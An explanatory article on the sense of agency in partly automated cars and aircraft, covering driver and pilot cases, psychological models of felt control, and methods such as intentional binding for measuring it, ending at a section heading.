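# Users' sense of control in self-driving cars and automated aircraft, and how design can preserve it

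## What it means to feel in control of an automated car or aircraft

Automation in cars and aircraft takes over steering, speed control and navigation, while a person stays in the driver's or pilot's seat and usually remains responsible for the journey. That person's job changes from moving the controls to watching a machine move them. Felt control, which psychologists call the *sense of agency*, is the experience of causing and controlling events through one's own actions. Much of what psychologists know about it comes from laboratory tasks with key presses and hand movements, and from research on schizophrenia, in which some patients feel that they don't control their own actions. Engineers took up the subject because automation seems to weaken the sense of agency.

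### A car in a bend, an aircraft without cabin pressure

Some drivers take over from automation even when they expect it to complete the manoeuvre safely. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, software that steered, braked and accelerated while the driver supervised. They asked when and why people switched it off. One driver described taking over quickly in corners that the car would probably have managed safely, because "it doesn't drive like me". Another said that the car usually did the right thing, but later than they would have, and that they pretty much always took over at that point. We can't tell from the interviews how common this reaction is, because the software is now old and the researchers recruited through Tesla forums and social media. The researchers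 also did not mention control in their question.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop with two pilots and no passengers aboard, lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet out of Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The pressure loss also automatically triggered Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which selects an airport, flies there and lands without human help. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a synthetic voice then broadcast "pilot incapacitation" to the tower at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and the controller told another pilot that the King Air had no radio.

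Both pilots were conscious, and one had already reported the pressure loss on the emergency frequency. The Air Current describes a recording in which a crew member says they can talk only on that frequency, and another voice explains that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. The crew left Autoland engaged, and it landed the aircraft safely. The operator later said that they chose to leave it engaged because of icing, cloud, mountains and an unexplained failure, and that they were ready to resume manual control.

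AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?* described the two pilots as "passengers by choice". They had not spoken publicly when these accounts appeared, so whether they felt like passengers is unknown. The accounts establish only the outward ways in which they were displaced. The automated system reported them incapacitated, and they could not correct it on the tower's frequency without giving up the automation they had decided to keep.

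### The machinery

Partly automated cars rely mainly on two functions. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane. SAE International, an engineering society, classifies such systems by how much of the driving they perform. The table condenses the 2014 wording of its standard, which *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) reproduces.

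| SAE level | What the system does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Nothing beyond warnings or brief interventions | Drive |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Do everything else |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervise throughout and do everything else |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives, in certain conditions | Respond when the system asks |
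| 4, high automation | Drives, in certain conditions, even if the driver ignores a request | Nothing while it operates |
| 5, full automation | Drives wherever and whenever a human could | Nothing |

A car with adaptive cruise control alone is Level 1, and one that also has lane centring is Level 2. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that most systems on sale are still Level 2. For the driver, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, because at Level 2 they must notice trouble unprompted, whereas at Level 3 they may wait for a takeover request, a signal that they must resume control.

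In an aircraft, an autopilot moves the flight controls to hold a heading, an altitude or a path, and an autothrottle sets engine power to hold a speed. The crew enter the route in the flight management system, a computer that gives the autopilot and autothrottle targets along the way. Some aircraft also have envelope protection, which prevents or resists any command, including the pilot's, that would take the aircraft outside safe limits of speed or attitude. Garmin built Autoland largely by combining parts it already had. On activation, Autoland engages the autopilot and autothrottle, holds the wings level or climbs clear of terrain, and computes a destination and a route.

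### Feeling and judgement

The sense of agency has two layers. *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) calls the lower layer the *feeling of agency*, an automatic, unreflective sense of whether one is the source of an event. The higher layer, the *judgement of agency*, is a belief about who caused the event, based on the feeling as well as context, background knowledge and social norms. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) describes the feeling as a background buzz that accompanies voluntary action when people aren't thinking about it.

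The feeling of agency and the judgement of agency can differ. Moore's example is a person alone in a room whose action has an unexpected result. The surprise weakens the feeling of agency, but because nobody else is present, the person concludes that they must have caused the result. Something similar probably happens routinely on a flight deck. A pilot who dials a higher altitude into the autopilot doesn't pull on the control column, so there is little to produce a feeling of agency, but the pilot will still correctly judge that they made the aircraft climb. If a designer asks pilots afterwards how much control they had, their answers will mostly reflect this judgement.

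### Where the sense of agency comes from

One long-standing explanation is the comparator model, which psychologists borrowed from research on how the brain controls movement. Suppose a driver wants to move half a metre to the left.

1. The intention produces a command to the arm muscles.
2. The brain keeps a copy of that command and uses it to predict what the driver should shortly feel and see: so much resistance in the wheel, so much drift across the lane.
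3. The real sensations arrive.
4. The brain compares them with the prediction. A match yields a sense of agency, and a mismatch weakens it.

When lane centring pushes back against the wheel, the car drifts less than the driver's command predicted, and felt control drops. If the car changes lane unaided, the driver has issued no command, so there is no copy of one and no prediction to compare with the car's movement. On this account, automation removes the signals that felt control depends on.

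The model does not easily explain several findings. Synofzik and colleagues cite an experiment in which people kept their arms still while a helper's hands appeared where their own would have been. When the participants heard each movement described in advance, they reported a sense of agency over the helper's hands, although they had sent no command to their muscles. The evidence for the model is also stronger for control of the body than for control of external objects, a distinction that *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* draws from its own measurements and earlier work. This is a problem for applying the model to cars, because a car is outside the body and Wen, Kuroki and Asama regard only external agency as relevant to driving automation.

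*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people feel in control when an outcome matches their prediction or when it matches their goal. In each of two experiments, 16 people flicked a pen across a graphics tablet to hit a target on a screen, with the arm under a cloak and the cursor invisible. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but on some trials the colour was false, so that a hit near the target's edge turned it red or a near miss turned it green. Participants rated how responsible they felt for the colour on a scale from 0 to 100. If prediction matters, ratings should be high for a true signal even when it is red, because the movement itself would have led participants to expect a miss. Instead, ratings were higher when the target turned green, whether or not participants had hit it,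 and in the first experiment the statistical comparison favoured the goal explanation by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰.

The result may not fully apply to driving, because these movements were single quick flicks with hardly any feedback along the way, whereas a driver steers and corrects continuously. But it fits the Tesla driver in the bend rather well, if how a driver takes a corner counts as part of what they intend.

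The main rival to the comparator model keeps prediction and demotes it. On the cue-integration account the brain has several clues to who caused an event: the predicted feedback, the visible result, prior beliefs, even whether the result was pleasant. It weights each by its reliability. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, state the idea in Bayesian terms, and Synofzik and colleagues borrow the rule from research on perception, where a cue that varies a lot counts for little. In its standard form, for independent cues, the weight of cue *i* is

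w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ_j (1/σ_j²)

where σ² is the variance, or noisiness, of a cue. Some invented numbers show how this works. If the driver's prediction has a variance of 1 and the visible path of the car a variance of 4, the prediction gets a weight of 0.8 and the path 0.2. Let an unpredictable steering assistant raise the variance of the prediction to 16, and the weights swap. The driver's sense of agency now depends mostly on whether the car ended up in the right place.

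Moore describes an experiment that used key presses and tones to test how prediction and outcome contribute to the sense of control. It measured intentional binding, the shortening of the perceived time between a voluntary action and its effect. When a tone nearly always followed the key press, binding appeared even on trials without a tone. When a tone was unlikely, binding appeared only on trials where it sounded. So people relied on prediction when the tone was predictable, and otherwise on the outcome.

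*The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) reports an experiment closer to steering. Seventeen people used two keys to guide a moving dot into a square as fast as possible. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the 60 trials, without their knowledge, the computer ignored any key press that would have turned the dot away once it was heading roughly towards the square. At the two longer delays, people finished sooner with this help and rated their control higher, even though the computer was discarding a good part of their commands. At 100 milliseconds, the help changed neither their speed nor their ratings.

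Cue integration can explain this because a long delay makes prediction unreliable and leaves success as the better clue. A defender could similarly answer Schreiner and colleagues that a hidden arm and an invisible cursor make for poor predictions, while a green square is unmistakable. This flexibility is also a weakness, because the account can fit almost any result unless somebody measures the reliability of each cue beforehand. The disagreement matters less for design, since both camps now accept that the outcome can sustain felt control when the user's own movements contribute little. Designers can use this to preserve a sense of control, but it may also leave users feeling more in control than they are.

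### Felt control, actual control, authority and responsibility

The worry is that felt control can rise while *actual control*, meaning how far the user's inputs make a difference to what the vehicle does, falls. Everyday life has plenty of examples. Moore mentions a survey of pedestrian crossings in New York, where most of the buttons did nothing because timers ran the lights, and people went on pressing them. The opposite mismatch occurs too. Crossing the two kinds of control gives four situations:

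| | High actual control | Low actual control |
|---|---|---|
| **High felt control** | A driver steers an ordinary car by hand along a clear road | An assistant silently cancels a driver's steering errors, and the driver credits the clean line to their own skill |
| **Low felt control** | A supervising driver can take the wheel back at any moment, but the car takes the bend in a way the driver never would | A passenger sits in an aircraft that Autoland is landing after the only pilot has collapsed |

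The cells show only the extremes, since how much people feel in control and how much machines respond to what they do both vary by degree. The evidence for the top right cell comes from the dot experiment, so applying it to real vehicles is a plausible extrapolation. This cell is also the most dangerous of the four, because users can't tell from their experience that there is a problem.

The King Air crew are hard to place in any one cell, partly because their feelings are unknown and partly because their actual control could be called high or low. The operator described Garmin's emergency systems as binary, all or nothing. The pilots could have regained control of the whole aircraft at once by cancelling Autoland, but unless they did, they could not even choose a radio frequency. Their control was low if control means the influence a user is exerting now, and high if it means the influence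 they could exert by taking over. Both definitions are defensible, so a designer has to say which one they are using.

*Authority* is a separate matter, concerning whose command prevails when the user and the automation disagree. The King Air's pilots kept legal authority throughout because aviation rules make the pilot in command the final authority over the flight, and they kept practical authority because they could cancel the automation. Envelope protection can give the automation authority over certain commands, so a pilot who is flying by hand, and feels that they are, may still not get the steeper bank they ask for.

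*Responsibility* means having to answer for the result, and it does not decrease in proportion to control. Ordinarily the two go together. As George and colleagues point out, a car driver has far more of both than a train passenger. With Level 2 automation, however, the driver does less but remains just as liable. The gap between control and responsibility was wider still in the King Air. The approved manual supplement restricted Autoland to emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation and described its workings only in outline. It did not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing and go around for another attempt, which a monitoring pilot would want to know. The Air Current judged that the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed for a failed landing, whether or not they had the information to supervise properly. Philosophers and engineers who want to close such gaps speak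 of *meaningful human control*, which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that responsibility for its behaviour be traceable to a person.

### The design conflict

For decades, interface designers have had a rule to "support an internal locus of control". It is the seventh of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's rules of interface design, as quoted in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014). The reason given is that people strongly want to feel in charge of a system and to see it respond to what they do.

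A word processor can easily make users feel in control because they are acting all the time. Automation in a vehicle is meant to remove actions, which are the source of that feeling on the comparator account. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian and colleagues used a flight simulator and found that the sense of agency fell as the level of automation rose. The goal-based findings suggest that a vehicle might partly preserve the feeling by doing what its user intended, in the way they intended, even when the user isn't acting. Similarly, Wen, Kuroki and Asama propose that in driving, the comparison that matters may be between the vehicle's movement and the driver's intention.

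Whether engineers should try to preserve a feeling of control depends on what it does for people, and claims about its effects go beyond the evidence. The most common claim is about safety. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* reports a proposal that losing the sense of agency is one cause of out-of-the-loop problems, in which supervisors no longer follow a task closely enough to resume it well. Wen, Kuroki and Asama similarly suggest that drivers who feel no agency may treat a Level 2 car as if it were Level 3. They cite a study in which reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and watch the road, yet some still failed to stop the car from hitting an obstacle. The study shows that holding the wheel and watching the road are not enough to ensure that drivers intervene, but it doesn't show that a lack of felt control caused the failures.

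However, some evidence suggests that people take fewer risks when they feel less in control. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) had students inflate a balloon on a screen for money. Each pump raised both the payout and the chance of a burst that would wipe it out. Counting only balloons that didn't burst, students stopped after about 17 pumps on average when they pumped by hand, and after about 15 when the computer pumped and they only chose when to stop. A second experiment varied how much of the starting action the computer took over. More automation went with less felt control and less risk-taking, and the drop in felt control statistically accounted for the whole effect. These results come from an on-screen task with small sums of money and may not apply to driving, but if they do, restoring drivers' sense of control could make them take more risks.

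Acceptance may also depend on felt control. Nordhoff and De Winter's interviews show that people switch off automation that behaves unlike them, losing whatever safety benefit it had. But the same drivers also complained of sudden braking and swerves into other lanes, which would put anyone off regardless of how much control they felt. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* links both felt control and acceptability to how reliable the assistance is, so the two could rise together without either causing the other. The direction of the link between reliability and felt control is also unsettled. Chen and Zhang found more felt control with more reliable assistance, but they cite an earlier experiment that found less.

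The argument from responsibility rests on research, summarised by George and colleagues, showing that people who feel they did not cause an action are less willing to accept moral responsibility for its outcome. Limerick and colleagues think the balance between assistance and agency is especially important where a human supervisor is responsible for the failures of an automated task. On this view, a Level 2 driver who still feels in control will keep behaving like someone responsible for the car. That may be right, but people can also feel responsible for things they did not cause. Schreiner and colleagues mention typists who accepted responsibility for errors that had been inserted into their text without their knowledge. A driver in the top right cell of the table could likewise take the blame for a crash they had no means of preventing.

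## Measuring felt control

Engineers can work out a driver's actual control from the vehicle's logs by checking how far its path changes when the driver turns the wheel. Felt control doesn't appear in the logs, so an evaluator has to ask people about it or infer it from how they perceive time, how their brains respond, or what they do with their eyes and hands.

### Asking people

Most researchers measure felt control by asking people about it. Wen and colleagues describe three formats: a yes-or-no question about whether the person controlled something, a choice between categories such as one's own control and someone else's, and a rating on a scale, often from 1 to 7. Ratings take little effort to collect and give a number for comparing designs. They can also pick up the effects of small interventions. In one driving-simulator study that the review describes, people reported less agency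 than in manual driving even though the assistance steered only when the car was leaving the road. The reviewers think drivers probably detected the interventions easily and reflected them in their answers.

If so, the ratings may partly reflect what drivers noticed rather than what they felt. People who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to give each one a different rating, whether or not it felt different. For example, when experimenters delay the feedback from an action, participants rate their control steadily lower as the delay grows, although they still perceive that they caused the feedback. An evaluator who lets each driver try three assistance settings in one afternoon should expect some of this effect. Testing each setting on a separate group avoids the problem but requires more drivers, because people differ in how they use a rating scale.

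It is also hard to choose when to ask. Asking in the middle of a bend interrupts the driving. If users are asked at the end of the trip, they give an overall assessment, which may hide a few seconds when they felt little control and will mostly reflect their judgement of agency rather than their feeling of it.

### Timing an action and its effect

Intentional binding is the best-known attempt to measure the feeling of agency without mentioning control to participants. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) introduced it in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*. Nine people watched a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. In baseline blocks, they either pressed a key when they liked or heard a tone, and reported where the clock hand had been at that moment. In other blocks, the key press produced a tone 250 milliseconds later, and they reported the time of either the press or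 the tone. For comparison, the researchers made participants' hands twitch with a magnetic pulse to the brain's motor cortex, or applied a pulse elsewhere that clicked but caused no movement. The table gives the shifts in reported times from baseline.

| What came before the tone | Shift in its perceived time | Shift in the tone's perceived time |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier |
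| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later |
| Click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier |

A voluntary press and its tone seemed 61 milliseconds closer together, while a twitch and its tone seemed farther apart. The effect only shows up in averages over many trials, because the reports varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of roughly 60 to 90 milliseconds.

Binding also depends on delay. In a follow-up with 12 students, the tone's perceived time shifted by 97 milliseconds when the tone always came 250 milliseconds after the press, but by only 11 when it always came after 650. When the delays varied unpredictably, the shift fell to 32 milliseconds at the 250-millisecond delay and disappeared at the longer ones. So if one interface responds more slowly than another, their binding scores may differ for that reason alone. Ivanof (2021) found in a doctoral thesis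 that the clock's speed and radius also significantly changed the result.

A driver can't watch a clock hand, so interval estimation is more practical in vehicles. People estimate how many milliseconds passed between an action and its effect. This leaves their eyes free, but it can't show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect shifted. *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) cites evidence that binding scores from the clock and interval methods are uncorrelated, so the two may not measure the same thing.

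Small changes in how people report an interval can also affect the results. In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026) had people online either type an estimate of the interval or reproduce it by pressing a key twice. The two methods gave different and often opposite patterns across delays from 200 to 2,600 milliseconds. The researchers concede that their comparison condition was flawed, because an interval that people only watched had a clearer starting point than one they began themselves, so the study cannot show which method was right. Because the methods still disagreed, an evaluator should choose one before collecting data and not compare its scores with scores from another.

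### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether drivers feel more agency over a lane-change button when a seat vibration confirms the press than when a chime does. The numbers in this example are invented. Thirty people try both versions in a simulator, and the confirmation comes 500 milliseconds after the press on average. They press the button themselves in half the blocks, and in the other half a motor pulls it down under their finger after a cue that makes the timing predictable.

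| Confirmation | Mean estimate, own press | Mean estimate, motor's press | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chime | 410 ms | 470 ms | 60 ms |
| Seat vibration | 370 ms | 420 ms | 50 ms |

If the evaluator looked only at people's own presses, vibration would seem to increase agency, because the estimates are 40 milliseconds shorter. But vibration also shortened the estimates, by 50 milliseconds, when the motor did the pressing. It seems to make the gap feel shorter regardless of who acts. Binding is what remains after subtracting this:

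binding = mean estimate for the motor's press − mean estimate for one's own press

*The sense of agency in near and far space* also notes that, in general, the error in a raw estimate is not a measure of binding. To compare the designs, the evaluator has to test the difference between their binding scores, even if only one design shows significant binding. Here the difference is 50 − 60 = −10 milliseconds. If its standard deviation across the 30 people is 40 milliseconds, its standard error is 40/√30, or about 7.3, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −25 to +5. The evaluator can't conclude that the designs differ, though a large advantage for vibration looks unlikely.

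Binding also can't show that a particular driver feels in control, although it can help to compare designs across a group. In *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, Saad, Musolino and Hemmer examined each person's results in two data sets that both showed the usual effect overall. In one set, 15 of 35 people had average binding in the wrong direction for either the action or the outcome, as did 11 of 20 in the other.

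### Buttons and steering wheels

Binding requires an action and an effect, each with a clear onset, and a gap between them. A button press followed by a confirmation meets these requirements, as in Berberian and colleagues' flight simulator, where participants pressed a button to engage a new heading and then estimated how long the message confirming success had taken to appear.

Steering has no single action or effect to time, because the driver makes constant small corrections and the car responds continuously. An experimenter could insert a delay between wheel and car, but Wen and colleagues point out that this would be unnatural and could badly disturb the driving. The driver would also have to keep stopping to give estimates. Researchers have used interval estimation in some continuous tasks on a screen, but adding a half-second lag to a car's steering would change the car being tested.

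### What binding tracks

Psychologists disagree about whether binding reflects intention at all. The main alternative explanation is that the brain perceives two events as closer together in time whenever it takes them to be cause and effect. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (Buehner, 2012) supports this explanation, reporting binding when a mechanical device, rather than a person, caused the outcome.

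Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, tested the idea in virtual reality. Participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand make the same movement, or saw the button go down by itself. Binding was as strong when they watched the hand as when they pressed, although they reported more agency when they pressed. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post by one of the team, explains that on this view intentions may not be special, because the brain binds any sensory signals that seem to share a cause. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the way twitch and tone seemed to move apart in Haggard and colleagues' study also fits causal inference well and is hard to explain by intention.

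Wiesing and Zimmermann failed to replicate Suzuki and colleagues' result in three experiments with 26 people each. Participants gave shorter estimates when they pressed the button than when they watched the virtual hand: 271 against 335 milliseconds in the first experiment, 315 against 351 in the second, and 378 against 410 in the third, which followed the original procedure most closely. They had suspected that the original study missed this difference because people tend to pull their estimates towards the middle of the range, but their own data didn't support this. They tentatively suggest that the original hand-tracking equipment was imprecise.

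These experiments favour intention over mere causality, but they do not separate intention from movement. Participants who pressed the button also moved and felt their arm move, whereas those who watched kept still. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*, separated the two. After a cross disappeared from the screen, participants pressed a key, the experimenter pushed their finger down on it, or a tone sounded. Another tone followed, and participants estimated the interval between the two events. A second experiment replaced the final tone with a visual signal. Estimates were no shorter for voluntary presses than for pushed ones, but both were shorter than for the external tone. The researchers conclude that binding comes from predicting events and combining sensory information. They also point out that in most earlier studies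 people could predict their own presses but not the movements that a machine or experimenter imposed on them, so an effect of predictability could have been mistaken for an effect of intention.

By contrast, *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* reports that binding clearly distinguished voluntary presses from presses produced by stimulating the muscles. A meta-analysis of 75 published studies, *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), also found stronger binding for more voluntary actions. The shift in perceived time was modest for the action and large for the outcome. But the outcome's shift also varied with the delay, with whether the outcome was pleasant, and with whether people saw, heard or felt it. The pooled results support a role for intention, but pooling can't remove a flaw that many of the studies share, such as unequal predictability.

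Both explanations may be partly right. In *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, children and adults judged the delay between two events to be longest when the events were unrelated, shorter when the experimenter caused the outcome, and shortest when they caused it themselves. A causal link was therefore enough to produce binding, but the effect was stronger when participants acted themselves.

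Cao (2023) offers a third explanation, based on attention to the clock. People attend to a different part of the dial when a press and a tone occur together than when either occurs alone, and this changes the position they report. A model built on measurements of attention reproduced the binding effect. Haggard and colleagues had rejected attention as an explanation, partly because the click without movement produced almost no shift. But they did not address where on the dial people were attending, so Cao's explanation is still a problem for clock studies. It doesn't apply directly to interval estimates, which need no clock.

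Evaluators can treat binding as evidence that people perceive a causal link between a press and its effect. Voluntary action probably strengthens binding, but binding isn't a pure measure of felt control. Researchers can easily forget this when a result is the opposite of what they expected. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a virtual-reality study, participants perceived the longer delays as shorter after passive actions than after active ones. The researchers concluded that participants had no implicit sense of agency, but the measure may have failed instead.

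### Gesture controls that drivers can feel

Evangelou, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) used both ratings and interval estimates in a driving simulator study, *Mid-Air Haptic Feedback Improves Implicit Agency and Trust*. Thirty participants drove round a track and, when asked, held up three or four fingers beside the steering wheel to select the seat temperature or the fan speed. The system confirmed the gesture after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds, either with a tone or with mid-air haptic feedback, which is focused ultrasound felt on the hand. Participants said aloud how long the delay had seemed, 24 times in each condition. In a passive condition, they made no gesture and estimated the gap between two tones as they drove. They also rated their control over the gesture and how far it had caused the feedback, once for each type of feedback.

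The estimates averaged 306 milliseconds with haptic feedback, 388 with tones and 380 in the passive condition. Ratings of control and causation did not differ significantly between haptic feedback and tones, though participants trusted the system more with haptic feedback. The researchers infer that haptic feedback strengthened the feeling of agency without changing the judgement of agency.

That is possible, but the study has the weakness illustrated by the worked example. The passive condition used only tones, so the ultrasound may have made intervals seem shorter whether or not the driver had acted. The researchers acknowledge that a passive haptic condition would settle this, although they think earlier work makes this explanation unlikely. The meta-analysis also raises doubt, because it found that binding varies with which sense perceives the outcome. The ratings might have missed a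 real difference, because participants gave them only once per condition. Two of the five researchers worked for Ultraleap, which makes the haptic device. The study also concerns agency over the fan and the seat, which could be high even in a car that drives itself.

### Sensations and brain signals

Sensory attenuation is another indirect measure. People feel a touch or hear a sound as weaker when they produce it themselves, which is why it is hard to tickle oneself. An evaluator could deliver the same vibration after a driver presses a button and again without a press, and ask how strong each one felt. According to Wen and colleagues, the difference shrinks as the delay between action and sensation grows, but only up to about 200 milliseconds. The measure is therefore a poor choice for slow responses such as a lane change or a climb. It also often fails to match people's ratings of their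 sense of agency when goals and beliefs shape it, as they do in most driving.

Researchers can record a driver's brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, without asking the driver anything. When people feel that they caused an event, the brain's electrical responses about 100 and 300 milliseconds after it tend to be smaller. During continuous steering, though, the responses to successive events overlap too much to separate. Researchers have instead looked at brain rhythms of 8 to 12 cycles per second, which weaken when people feel in control of a continuous movement.

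Agency is hard to infer from these brain rhythms because they also weaken when people prepare to move or pay attention to something. A driver who has just noticed a cyclist might therefore show the same signal as one who feels in control. Muscle activity and electrical noise from the surroundings make the recordings even harder to interpret. Brain signals may help explain a difference in felt control that an evaluator has already found in a laboratory, but they aren't reliable enough to establish one in a vehicle.

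### What drivers do

Wen and colleagues propose tracking felt control during a drive through physiological signals such as those above, attention, and actions that show a motive to control the car. They include attention because people pay more attention to objects they can control better. A camera can track whether a driver looks where the car is going, and sensors can record how the driver moves the wheel and pedals. Wen and colleagues cite simulator research in which the link between gaze and steering weakened as automation increased, perhaps because drivers with little control had less motive to exercise it.

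Gaze and steering can be measured continuously without interrupting anyone, but they depend on more than felt control. Drivers look around more at a busy junction and steer less on a straight road, however much in control they feel. A driver may also stop steering because they trust the assistance.

Wen and colleagues therefore suggest adding a small probe disturbance. Lane centring might let the car drift slightly off its line while the evaluator records whether and how quickly the driver corrects it. They expect a correction only from drivers who still feel agency and are watching for errors. This is the most promising of their ideas for steering, because it uses an action that drivers would make anyway. But they propose the probe without testing it, and a driver who feels no agency may still grab the wheel in alarm, while one who feels fully in control may let a harmless drift pass. A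 probe also makes the automation less reliable, which could change how much control the driver feels. Until somebody checks the responses against ratings, they are better evidence of readiness to intervene than of felt control.

### Which measures to combine

For a car, ratings should be the main measure, supplemented by driving behaviour. After each short stretch of driving, the evaluator should ask separately how much control the driver felt over the car's path, whether they could have changed it, and how responsible they would have been for a collision. If there are enough participants, different groups should try different designs, and everyone should also drive manually as a baseline. Cameras and sensors can record gaze, steering and pedal use throughout, to show when a driver disengaged during a stretch they later rated as fine. For now, probe disturbances should be used only in a simulator.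 Interval estimation should be added only for discrete controls, such as a lane-change button, and it needs a passive condition with the same feedback.

Interval estimation is more useful in a cockpit, because pilots give the autopilot many of their commands by pressing a button and waiting for a response. In a simulator, an evaluator can use it to compare ways of confirming those commands, keeping the delays identical, and ask for ratings after each phase of flight. Gaze recordings can show whether the pilots looked at the confirmation. When the crew fly by hand, the evaluator should drop interval estimation and use the same measures as for a car. If ratings and binding disagree, the evaluator should report both without treating the binding score as more accurate. Neither measure replaces a separate test of how far the aircraft responds to the pilots' commands.

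## Deciding how much to automate

Experiments have found different effects of automation on users' sense of control. In some, it drops each time the machine takes over another part of the task. In others, it holds steady, or even rises, until the machine is doing nearly everything. The results differ partly because the researchers automated different things. Some took whole steps away from the user, such as choosing a heading, while others left the user steering and had the machine correct the movement.

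### Taking steps away from the operator

The clearest evidence of a steady decline comes from Berberian and colleagues' flight simulator study, *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, with no particular expertise in flying, watched their aircraft follow a planned route until another aircraft got in the way, which the simulator marked with a red circle. Avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. A green light and a sound confirmed that the heading was engaged. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and participants estimated the delay.

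| Level of automation | Detects the conflict | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Machine | Machine | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Participants completed nine trials at each level and then rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. With each increase in automation, their estimates of the delay grew longer (F(3,36) = 26.15, p < .01) and their ratings fell (F(3,36) = 46.20, p < .01). F is the ratio of the variation between levels to the remaining variation, and p is the probability of differences at least this large if automation had no effect. Both effects were large, with partial eta squared of 0.69 and 0.79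 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within each person, longer estimates tended to accompany lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84. The researchers interpreted the longer estimates as a sign of weaker binding, and therefore of a weaker sense of agency.

The comparison with full automation is the least informative part of the study, because participants pressed nothing in that condition. They judged the time from a green light they had only watched, so the different starting event may have changed their estimates. Their ratings of whether they had caused the result are hardly surprising, since they had done nothing.

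The other three levels make a better comparison because participants pressed the same button and judged the same interval in each. Their estimates lengthened when the machine chose the heading, and lengthened again when it also set that heading. Berberian and colleagues conclude that selecting and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency, as does the final press. If so, a designer who automates a decision but leaves the pilot a button to confirm it preserves only part of the pilot's sense of control.

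At the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, automation had no significant effect on the estimates. This is hard to reconcile with simpler experiments, in which binding usually weakens at longer delays. The researchers suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that varies with the task. The result doesn't show that a fast response protects felt control, because participants gave only one rating per level, after a mixture of delays.

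Chen and Zhang's second balloon experiment divided a much simpler action between person and computer, and felt control also fell as automation rose. With no automation, the 43 students started the pump by pressing any key whenever they liked. At the next level, the computer told them which key to press. At the third, it also told them when to press it, and at the last, it started the pump itself. Chen and Zhang also describe a 2023 study by Zanatto and colleagues, which found that people felt less in control when a machine restricted what they did or whether they did it, but not significantly less when it restricted only the timing.

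Automating timing may therefore reduce users' sense of control less than automating the other choices, though probably only where a short delay has no consequences. Timing clearly mattered to the Tesla drivers who took over because the car acted later than they would have.

### When the operator is busy

Workload complicates the decline in users' sense of control as automation increases. In *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021) tested 180 people online. One group pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone between 1,250 and 2,250 milliseconds later. Another group pressed the key after the computer warned them to, and in the last group the computer triggered the tone. Participants then reproduced the interval by pressing the space bar twice. On average, they made it 29 milliseconds too short when they chose when to press, 31 too long when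 the computer warned them, and 84 too long when the computer triggered the tone.

Participants also had to remember either two or eight letters throughout. The heavier load made a difference only in the group that acted on a warning, where the average error rose from 2 to 61 milliseconds. *Human-machine sense of agency* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) used shorter delays of 500 to 1,500 milliseconds and found that binding was strongest when both automation and workload were low.

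Extra work lengthened the estimates in Zanatto's warned group, which is a reason to test prompted actions under realistic workload. A pilot who feels responsible for acting on a prompt in a quiet simulator may feel less so while also handling a radio call and a checklist. The finding also makes workload alone a less likely explanation for Berberian and colleagues' results, because their participants gave the shortest estimates under full operator control, where they presumably worked hardest.

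Zanatto and colleagues recommend giving instructions about two seconds before the user has to act. Their experiment doesn't support that figure, because it varied the delay between the key press and the tone. To find the best lead time, they would have had to vary the time between the instruction and the key press.

### Improving a movement the user is making

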